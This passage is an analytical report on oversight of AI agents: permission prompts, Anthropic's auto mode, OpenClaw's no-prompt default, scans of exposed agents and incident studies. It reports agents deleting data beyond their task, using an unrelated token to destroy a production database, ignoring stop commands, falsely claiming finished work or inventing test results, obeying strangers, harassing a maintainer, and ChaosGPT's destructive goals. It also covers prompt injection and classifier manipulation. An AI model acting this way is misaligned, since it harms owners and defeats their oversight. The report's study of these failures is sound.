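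### Sandboxes and changes that can be undone

Anthropic says its sandbox cuts permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, and no published figure shows how much harm sandboxing prevents in Claude Code.

Sandboxes also interfere with ordinary work. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they can block test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses respond to a blocked command by offering to run it again without the sandbox. In all 11 of the paper's tests with hidden damage, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, and Codex then asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but none of its hidden effects. Repeated requests push people to turn the sandbox off, just as they push people to turn off permission prompts.

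That paper studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, then presents an alternative called YoloFS. It sits between the agent and the disk and keeps the agent's changes in a holding area. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and keeps or discards them. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS still asks before a command reads files in the user's home directory, and it names the file.

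In each of the 11 tests, a routine command such as a code formatter also destroyed something. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tests and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tests. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with almost the same success rate.

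The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes stood out. On a real project, the final review might list hundreds of files, and a tired user could approve it as quickly as any prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested YoloFS, apparently without the final human review. On the tasks with hidden damage, harm fell by half to 35.3%, but on the other set it was 21.2%, slightly more than with no check. The holding area protects local files but can't take back a password that the agent has already sent.

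### From an option to the default

When Anthropic previewed auto mode in March, it warned that the mode reduced risk but did not eliminate it, and recommended using it in isolated environments. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it no longer recommended isolation but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Much of the evidence for this change compares auto mode with users who click without reading, and auto mode does well in that comparison. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. It is also clearly better than bypass mode.

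Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who read every prompt. There may be few such users, but a default applies to them too, and a new user who would have read every prompt may never see one worth reading.

The safety benefit of auto mode also depends on how much more work people give their agents. If auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions, an agent would have to attempt nearly six times as many as in bypass mode for the same number to get through. At the rates of harm that Wu, Chen and colleagues found on their first set of tasks, a third more work would cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes, though keener users probably adopted it first. Whether auto mode makes agents safer overall therefore depends heavily on which test is closer to real use.

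Even a very accurate classifier would not keep the person informed, and the agent would wait for them only when the classifier objected. The classifier replaces only the person's role in refusing actions, and Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't fully fill even that role, because users' requests are imprecise. Their argument would predict the classifier's typical error, which is mistaking a vague request for consent. They also point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model that guards it. Anthropic reduces this danger by hiding file contents and the agent's explanations from the classifier.

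Auto mode probably preserves control over the agent while completing the removal of human oversight. For people who had stopped reading the prompts, it removes very little and adds a check that works better than they did. It also changes who removes the oversight. Someone in bypass mode chose to drop the prompts and had to accept a warning first, while a new user in auto mode made no such choice and may not know how often the classifier misses dangerous actions.

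That matters more with the extension to most Claude apps, which Anthropic announced in October, because its published figures cover only Claude Code. For everyday tasks such as email and purchases, the closest independent evidence is Yan's experiment, in which automated review did no better than the people who answered every prompt.

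## Always-on personal agents and the internet scans that count them

A coding agent usually finishes its task within minutes, but an always-on personal agent keeps running and can act while its owner is asleep. OpenClaw, an open-source program, made such agents popular in early 2026. Some copies are visible from the internet, and security companies have tried to count them with scans. Their totals range from about 21,000 to 500,000.

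### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer who gives his coding agent access to his whole projects folder, first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later.

The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer that stays on. A journalist who had used the program for a year recalls in Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* that the Mac mini was the favorite, though even an old Android phone would do. A program called the Gateway runs continuously on that computer and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company that charges for its use.

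Suppose the owner messages the agent from a train to move a dentist appointment to Friday. The Gateway checks that the sender is approved, then passes the message to the model with notes from earlier conversations. The Gateway then acts as the harness, fetching the calendar and carrying out the model's requests until the model writes a reply, which appears in the chat. A coding agent's user can usually watch the commands as they run, but the owner on the train sees little more than the reply.

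OpenClaw can act without a message from its owner. It runs the model at set intervals, a feature called the heartbeat, and can also run scheduled jobs. At three in the morning the agent might read a new email, decide it needs an answer and reply. It also saves notes in memory files and reads them back later, so a wrong note, or an instruction a stranger hid in an email, could still affect what it does the following week.

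Owners add abilities to their agents by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. According to Xataka, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in the project's store and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. The malware-checking service VirusTotal later joined the project to analyze the skills.

The agent also needs credentials for everything it manages. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes a folder that holds passwords and access tokens for the connected services. An intruder who took over the agent could also reach the owner's browser profiles and password manager files.

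### What it asks about before acting

By default, OpenClaw runs ordinary commands on the owner's machine without asking. *Exec approvals*, the project's guide to command permissions, lists the defaults in November 2026 as full access with prompts off. The project calls this "YOLO mode", the name Claude Code users give to bypass mode. An owner can confine the agent to a sandbox, but has to set one up.

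The default used to be stricter, at least on paper. An earlier code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, limited commands on the owner's machine to an approved list unless the owner chose otherwise. In April, version 2026.4.2 replaced this with the no-prompt setting (OpenClaw, 2026). The approved list may have protected fewer people than it seems to, because the earlier documentation said commands normally ran in the sandbox, and it is unclear what happened on machines without one.

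An owner who installed OpenClaw after April and runs it without approvals may never have switched anything off. Claude Code also reduced its prompts by default in 2026, but Anthropic replaced them with a classifier, whereas OpenClaw added no replacement.

The default could carry over to other agents too. OpenClaw can use Claude Code to do its work, and according to the May edition of OpenClaw's guide, it started Claude Code in bypass mode if its own prompts were off. According to the November edition, it starts Claude Code in normal mode but still applies its own rules to each request, so the result is much the same. These runs probably don't appear in Anthropic's 25% figure for bypass mode, which covers only interactive sessions.

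Owners who do turn approvals on get a fairly careful system. If the owner answers "always allow", OpenClaw now saves permission for that exact command in that folder only, whereas Claude Code's saved rules can cover every later command that fits a pattern. If an approved script changes before it runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. In May, OpenClaw's default was to run a command if nobody answered the prompt, but by version 2026.6.9 the default was to refuse it.

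As a middle option, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced the project's own auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the approved list and sends doubtful ones to the owner through Slack, Telegram or iMessage. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends it for coding agents. But the announcement kept the no-prompt default, citing "operator choice", and gave no figures on how often the second model makes mistakes.

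By default, OpenClaw does check who sends it messages. According to its introductory notes, an unknown person who writes to the agent directly must first be approved. This stops strangers from giving it orders in a chat, but they can still email the owner, and the agent may read those emails.

### The spread of personal agents

Censys counted about 1,000 visible copies at first and more than 21,000 less than a week later, at the end of January. Xataka's journalist recalls that the Mac minis with the most memory sold out, and that people in Shenzhen, China, queued in March to have the program installed. In mid-February OpenAI hired Steinberger, and the project moved to an independent foundation. The agents also had their own social network, Moltbook.

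Setting up early versions of OpenClaw took a lot of command-line work, which probably kept many people away. Version 2.0, described in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), made installation easier. The easier setup also brings in owners who are less likely to know what a shell command does or to look for the permission settings. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists another version on 10 November, so the project was still active a year after it began.

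By then it had many competitors. Nous Research offers Hermes, another open-source agent that owners run themselves, which Xataka's journalist now favors. Xiaomi and LG built their own agents on top of OpenClaw. Google has Gemini Spark, Meta launched an agent in September, and OpenAI's "dots" run around the clock on the company's servers.

Some of these products require more permission from their owners than OpenClaw does. KiloClaw, Kilo's version of OpenClaw, refuses all commands on the host machine until the owner lists the permitted ones, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. Anthropic's Claude Duet, released to a limited group of American subscribers in October, checks its owner's accounts every few hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet needs approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents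 or deletes files. It won't trade securities or move money between accounts at all.

Duet's prompts cover the actions that are hardest to undo, so owners should have fewer routine requests to click through, though they may not read the remaining prompts.

A company that hosts agents on its own servers could presumably halt all of them at once. OpenClaw has no central off switch, and each owner has to install security fixes separately, as Claw Times notes in a summary of a VentureBeat interview. With hosted agents, though, one bad update from a large company could affect every customer on the same day.

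Nvidia has taken a different approach with an isolation layer called OpenShell, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described in TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*. He argued that an agent should get only the access its task needs, which is close to Fisher's case for limiting credentials rather than approving commands. Huang also wants agents to be monitored continuously.

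### Why the scans disagree

An internet scanner sends requests to public internet addresses and records the responses. OpenClaw has a control page that the owner opens in a browser, normally on port 18789. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. If that port is open to the internet, a scanner can recognize the page from its title, its icon or other features.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Who counted, and how |
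|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys, by the title of the control page |
| More than 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, over the whole period |
| 40,214 | 9 February | SecurityScorecard, by the page's icon |
| More than 135,000 | By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in a later count |
| "Almost half a million" | March | A Cato Networks executive, in a live search of Censys data |
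| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts, in its own search of Censys data |

All of these organizations except CyberDesserts, a security blog, sell security products or data, and a large number brings them attention.

Part of the early increase came from a change in method. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies when it searched by page title, then 40,214 when it searched by icon. Techzine presents this as growth during the investigation, and some of it probably was, but an icon search can also find pages with unfamiliar titles, and the program had just changed its name twice. Censys searched only for titles containing "Moltbot" or "clawdbot", so it would have missed any copy that already used the name OpenClaw.

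The 40,214 figure is also generous, since only 23,505 of those copies showed an active control panel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the 40,214 copies shared 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had several copies or appeared several times. Bitsight's total, reported by Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, covers nearly two weeks and may include copies that were online for only a day.

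SecurityScorecard's total then more than tripled. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, described the new figure as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. The company's live dashboard refreshed every 15 minutes, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026). A running total like this can drift upward if it adds new machines faster than it drops those that have gone offline, though it isn't clear that this happened here. Penligent, a security vendor, relays a claim that the dashboard later passed 220,000, and advises readers not to argue over whether the right number is 40,000 or 220,000. That is sensible advice for someone securing an office network, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to compare the number of exposed agents with another figure.

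The March figure of 63,070 comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), though news reports tend to credit it to Censys. The blog searched Censys's data for machines that Censys had labeled as running OpenClaw, on four particular ports, and had scanned in the previous day or so. Censys doesn't seem to have published or confirmed the total.

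CyberDesserts concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February. It compares its own search with SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000, on the grounds that the two companies use similar methods. If it had used Censys's January count instead, it would have concluded that exposure had nearly tripled. Neither comparison is sound, because the searches differed. The number of exposed copies was probably higher at the end of March than at the end of January, but these figures don't show when it peaked or how far it had fallen since.

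The largest count, almost half a million copies of OpenClaw, has the weakest basis. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys during the VentureBeat interview at the RSAC security conference, and said the number had risen from 230,000 the week before. CyberDesserts searched Censys data at about the same time and found roughly an eighth as many copies as Maor. Maor most likely used a broader search, since more than 400,000 copies are unlikely to have vanished within days. He may have counted other pages that mention OpenClaw, but Claw Times doesn't give his search terms.

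### What an exposed control page can and can't reveal

Even a perfect count of exposed control pages wouldn't show how many agents are uncontrolled. Censys found that most of the copies it could reach still required a token, a kind of password, before anyone could use them. An exposed page doesn't show whether the owner has turned approvals on, whether the agent is in a sandbox or whether anyone reads what it does. All the scans in the table also predate the no-prompt default introduced in April, so the copies they found may not have been using it.

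Sources disagree about whether owners cause the exposure. According to Censys, OpenClaw listens only for connections from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard claims the program accepts connections from anywhere by default. The project's advice to reach a remote copy through an encrypted tunnel fits Censys's account. If Censys is right, people who exposed their agents had to do something to cause it, perhaps while following a careless guide.

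Scans also miss many agents. A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the network, so scans can't find an agent running on a Mac mini at home. They also miss agents that owners reach through a tunnel. Scanners most easily detect agents on rented cloud servers. About half of the copies that CyberDesserts found were on the servers of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

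Agents that internet scans can detect may be safer in one respect than those they can't. Someone who rents a server for the agent has at least kept it away from the photographs and documents on their own laptop. Someone who runs it on the laptop doesn't appear in the scans, but has given the agent access to those files. The separation isn't always complete. CyberDesserts found databases on thousands of the exposed machines, though it couldn't tell whether they held real data.

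The scans do contain some evidence of neglect. SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of the copies it found ran versions with flaws that would let an attacker take over the machine. The project had fixed those flaws on 29 January, about a week and a half before the company's report. That would be a short delay in updating ordinary software, but it is more serious for an agent that holds its owner's passwords. One of the flaws could also be used against copies that weren't exposed to the internet, if the owner clicked a malicious link.

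Estimating the number of uncontrolled agents from a scan would require knowing what share of copies are exposed and what share run without any check, and neither is known. If one owner in ten leaves the page open, 63,070 exposed copies would mean about 630,000 in total, and if one in a hundred does, 6.3 million. SecurityScorecard didn't claim to have measured autonomy. Its report *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argued that the immediate risk came from access and exposed infrastructure, and that talk of agents acting on their own had distracted people from it.

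### Personal agents in a test setting

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to handle files and run commands. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes in a friendly way and sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. Some used computing resources without limit, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The worst cases led to a partial takeover of the system. The paper also covers attempts that failed.

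Owner approval is designed for tools like coding agents, which normally take orders from one person at a keyboard. But a personal agent deals with everyone who writes to its owner. If it does what a stranger asks and its permission prompts are off, the owner has no chance to refuse the request.

In several cases, agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. This undermines the main kind of oversight left to someone who runs an agent overnight, which is checking its work afterward. An owner who reads "done" in a chat window on the way to work has little reason to look further, and doing so on a phone may be hard.

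The paper shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it reports cases rather than rates, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a hundred thousand such agents would do in a month. The participants were experts, and some of them were trying to cause failures, so an ordinary owner would presumably run into trouble less often. But the agents had working accounts and dealt with many people over many days, which is closer to real use than the brief, disposable scenarios in Qu's tests of coding agents.

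### Restrictions, and whether use fell

Official warnings focused on security. According to Techzine, Belgium's national cybersecurity center warned about the flaws in OpenClaw and stressed how much of the computer the agent needs to access.

CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 11 March Chinese authorities barred government agencies and state-run companies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. The ban extended to personal phones connected to company networks, and bank employees had to declare any copies they already had. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidizing companies that built on the program. The two policies are compatible, since officials can want a new industry and still keep its products off their own computers, but the subsidies make it hard to say that China as a whole discouraged use.

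The restrictions had no obvious effect. Three weeks later, half of the exposed copies that CyberDesserts found were still on Chinese cloud servers. The blog points out that these servers mostly belong to developers and startups, which the rules didn't cover.

Employers face a more awkward problem than governments do, because workers can install personal agents without asking anyone. An employee of the security firm Arcova argues in TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* that one assistant now combines access to email, documents and sometimes money, which companies used to protect separately. Employers can search their own networks for the program, but CyberDesserts notes that they would miss a copy that a worker runs on a private cloud account with work passwords. A ban may therefore push some agents out of the employer's sight, which is worse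 for oversight than having agents the company knows about.

None of this shows whether fewer people now use OpenClaw, because the scans count only open control pages. An owner who follows security advice and closes the page drops out of the count, but the agent keeps running with the same permissions. A fall in OpenClaw's own numbers would also be hard to interpret. Xataka's journalist has had a self-hosted agent ever since trying OpenClaw but recommends Hermes, and others may have moved to a large company's agent without going back to approving actions themselves.

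## Incident reports from unsupervised agents

An internet scan can find an agent's control page, but not what the agent has done to its owner's files. Most of that information comes from owners' bug reports and social media posts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Shawn Zhong and five colleagues, presents YoloFS and analyzes 290 public reports about coding agents.

### What the 290 reports contain

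The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, mainly Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Most (205) come from GitHub, where developers report faults to the makers of products. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

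Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm to somebody. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and the remaining 83 describe a flaw without any demonstrated damage. That last group presumably includes the feature requests on the list and more than a dozen complaints about agents that kept asking for approval after users had told them not to.

The sample is also uneven over time. About half of the Claude Code reports (49 of 97) have GitHub issue numbers above 32,000, and the numbering had only reached about 35,000. Those 49 probably describe the product as it was in early 2026, so the collection can't show whether accidents became more common over the two years.

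Zhong and colleagues assessed harm in the 207 reports of incidents and attacks. Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases where it was known whether the damage could be undone, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to recover from and 31% were easy to recover from. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people who recover their files quickly have little reason to report the incident.

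The agents usually did not acknowledge the harm they had caused. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results, and 21% acknowledged the harm and apologized. An owner who checked an overnight run by reading the agent's summary would have learned of the damage in about one case in five.

### How often the prompt was missing

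Most reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, usually by doing something the user hadn't intended. The harness contributed to 218, for example by blocking an agent from reading a file with one tool while letting it read the same file through a shell command. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to make a decision. At least six reports involved both problems.

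In the analysis of causes, 80 of the 290 reports (28%) involve automatic approval. The 290 include reports without any harm, so automatic approval could be involved in anywhere from none to 80 of the 158 confirmed incidents, or 0% to 51%.

The one-line summaries at the end of the paper show how differently prompts can fail.

| State of the prompt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Off, in Cursor's "YOLO mode" | The agent deleted everything on the user's computer, including Cursor, while converting a web project |
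| Off, in Codex's full-auto mode | The agent deleted personal photos over two days, despite a written rule that limited deletions to the project folder |
| Answered in advance | Gemini CLI deleted the contents of a home directory after the user clicked "allow always" while installing software |
| Shown but not read | A Claude Code user approved the deletion of configuration files several times without reading the prompts |
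| Shown in part | Codex displayed only the first of several chained commands |
| Skipped through a fault | Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor approved every shell command, though its settings required a prompt |
| Shown and effective | Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the prompt stopped it |

Anyone looking only at the settings would conclude that even the person with the faulty extension was supervising the agent, and that person probably thought so too. Some people also turn off a protection for one task and never turn it back on. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

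### Why 28% and 25% don't give a risk

Comparing the 28% with Anthropic's August figure, that 25% of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, would give the relative risk of working without prompts only if both figures described the same people. In that case, dividing each group's reports by its share of sessions would give 80/25, or 3.2, without prompts and 210/75, or 2.8, with them, a ratio of 1.14. Turning prompts off would then raise the risk of an accident by only 14%, close to the 16% calculated from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

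The match is a coincidence, because the ratio changes a great deal with assumptions that nobody can check.

| Assumption | Relative risk of working without prompts |
|---|---|
| 25% of sessions ran without prompts | 1.14 |
| 10% of sessions ran without prompts | 3.4 |
| 40% of sessions ran without prompts | 0.57 |
| 25%, but users without prompts report accidents half as often | 2.3 |
| 25%, but sessions without prompts contain three times as many actions, with risk measured per action | 0.38 |

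The 25% share of sessions without prompts comes from one product in the summer of 2026. The incident reports cover 13 products over the previous two years, and two-thirds of the reports concern products other than Claude Code. Across all those products, the share could easily have been 10% or 40%.

The units don't match either. An agent that works alone for an hour has far more chances to delete something than one whose session ends after four supervised commands, so unsupervised work could carry a higher risk per session but a lower risk per action. The label "auto-approved" may also cover saved permissions and other partial settings, which Anthropic's count of bypass sessions leaves out.

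Reporting habits could distort the ratio in either direction. Someone who accepted a warning before turning on bypass mode may expect little sympathy and say nothing. But people may be more likely to post about a wiped hard drive than a lost file, because it makes a better story.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Individual cases show more clearly whether a prompt would have helped. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let her OpenClaw agent work on her real email inbox after it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so.

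Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. She says her instruction was lost in the process. Willison also describes Yue's screenshots, in which the agent runs one command after another to clear out old mail. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it to stop three times. The agent kept going, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

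Accounts differ on whether she lost the emails. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says that the agent "attempted to delete" them, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written summary, says that it deleted hundreds. In the screenshots, a comment in one of the agent's commands reads "trash EVERYTHING", followed by a condition that spared recent mail and a list of messages to keep. The account was on Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the agent most likely moved emails to the trash without permanently deleting them. It isn't clear how many it moved or whether Yue restored them.

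PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of this was real, partly because Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own. Another X user said that doing so would have aborted the run. But she had little reason to invent a story that made her look careless, and she called it a "rookie mistake".

OpenClaw could ask for approval before running commands, but the screenshots show commands running without any request. Either approvals were off or Yue's settings let the mail program run without them. A prompt would probably have prevented the harm, because the agent would have had to wait for an answer and a command with the comment "nuke it" is hard to misread. Yue also wouldn't have needed to find the right word to stop the agent.

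Yue thought she had kept a human check on her agent, but it was only an instruction in the conversation. The same thing has happened to other users. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of agents losing an instruction when a long session was condensed, and 38 of agents ignoring an instruction they still had. A count based on owners' descriptions would have classed Yue's agent as supervised, while one based on settings probably would not.

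### Two production databases

Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, had a similar failure in July 2025. Its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the service. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to make more changes without his permission. The news broke on X, and according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the attention forced Replit to update its agent. Lemkin's rule was also only a sentence in a chat. If the harness had asked him before the agent changed the database, he would very likely have refused, because he had just forbidden changes. Replit's response included separating live databases from development ones, which also protects users who don't read prompts.

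The second case is harder to judge. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the main first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a way to authenticate and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know that it could also delete live data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so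 they were deleted too, and PocketOS was left with a backup from three months earlier. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Cursor can ask the user to approve commands, but Crane doesn't say whether it was set to do so, or whether anyone saw this command. If a prompt appeared, it would have shown the word `volumeDelete` in a task that involved no deletion, which should have been enough to make an attentive reader refuse. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who knew the agent was working in the test environment might have assumed, like the agent, that the volume held test data.

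Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is plausible, but the model wrote it afterward in answer to an angry question, so it isn't a record of why the agent acted. Crane had also contacted lawyers and had reason to stress the vendors' failures over his own decision to leave a powerful token where the agent could find it.

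Two other protections would have worked without anyone reading a prompt. A token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. According to Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, volumes deleted through the company's website already had a 48-hour delay, but the agent had sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended the delay. Crane wrote his post when the loss still looked permanent, so a study that relied on it would have recorded three months of data as lost. Some of the data described as permanently lost in the 290 reports may also have been recovered later.

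### Codex with the prompts off

In the clearest case of a user who had turned prompts off, the Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project folder while in Full Access mode. Zhong and colleagues cite the case as a total loss of personal data without backups. According to their summary, at least eight more users reported the same behavior.

Whether a prompt would have saved the files depends on what the command looked like. In a similar Codex report, the agent issued a command to delete one folder, but the command passed through several Windows shells, which misinterpreted it and deleted the contents of the whole workspace. A prompt would have shown the right folder, and a careful user would have approved it. In the 370 GB case, a prompt would have helped if the agent had chosen the wrong files, but not if Windows misinterpreted a correct command.

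These users may have had reasons besides tedium for switching to Full Access. According to several other reports, faults in Codex's Windows sandbox, including one that blocked every command, forced people to disable the sandbox or use Full Access. Such users wanted a working product more than an unsupervised agent, so repairing the sandbox might protect them more than warning them about the risks.

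### Counting misbehavior on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count such events as they happen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these on a nine-point scale for evidence of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user doesn't share. 895 posts scored five or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

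The 698 incidents include behavior that was covert or misaligned but not both, so not all of them are cases of scheming. Of these, 516 scored five, which means the evidence favored a worrying explanation over a mundane one but was partial, concerned something minor or raised doubts about credibility. Only one incident scored eight, and none scored nine.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. The model's agreement with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model is therefore about as good a judge as a person, but neither can tell whether a screenshot is genuine or shows the whole conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Those reports can alert regulators to possible problems, but they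 can't be used to work out how often a medicine causes harm.

The method also deliberately leaves out many ordinary accidents. Under the scoring instructions, the model must assume a mundane error when in doubt, so a drive wiped by a misread command would probably score below five, while Zhong's study would count it. The two totals therefore can't be added together. The think tank's count also doesn't record whether the user had turned permission prompts off.

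Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about AI misbehavior doesn't seem to explain the rise. But the last month began on 9 February, just after OpenClaw became popular, and many more people may have been running agents by then. If the number of agent sessions also rose about fivefold, the number of incidents per session stayed about the same.

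The think tank has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers using AI at work. The observatory says the true number is probably higher, because an incident counts only if somebody notices it and posts about it on X. AInauten, a news aggregator, relays a count of more than 300 for July, almost double June's. If the method hasn't changed, June's count was well below the 319 of February and March, so the number has not climbed steadily.

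### What is missing without a count of sessions

To estimate risk from any of these totals, researchers would need to know how many sessions ran in each permission mode and how much work the agents did in them, including the sessions where nothing went wrong. Without those figures, 80 reports of automatic approval could reflect a high or low rate of incidents.

Incident reports also make prompts look less useful than they are. Suppose agents propose 100 dangerous commands to people who still have their prompts on, and these people refuse 14, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The other 86 run, and some of the victims complain. Nobody has much reason to report the 14 refusals, so the prompt seems to have failed every time. The Copilot user who reported that a prompt saved a folder is a rare exception.

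Incident reports also leave out harm that nobody notices. In 8% of Zhong's reports with information on this, the affected user never found out, and a security researcher reported the incident instead. In most of these cases, an agent silently sent out passwords. An owner who doesn't watch the agent is less likely to notice a leak like that, so the reports may understate the harm from unsupervised agents.

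The reports also don't usually show what the owner intended. The incident that scored eight began when an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Readers of the post couldn't tell whether the owner had left the agent unsupervised or had set it up to harass people. This became clearer only when the owner published the agent's standing instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say were not explicitly designed to cause such behavior.

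## Agents released on purpose without control

The operator of the Matplotlib agent deliberately ran it without human checks as an experiment. Few such releases by individuals are well documented, and most accounts come from the operators, their victims or reporters who saw a video. The best-known example, ChaosGPT, came almost three years earlier and had an openly destructive goal.

### ChaosGPT

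Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model work towards a goal in many steps, came out on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. Six days later, a YouTube video showed a modified version called ChaosGPT. Its user had given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal.

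ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service for developers, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other AI agents. It began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then reasoned that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people on Twitter (now X) without breaking the law. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* a day after the video, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

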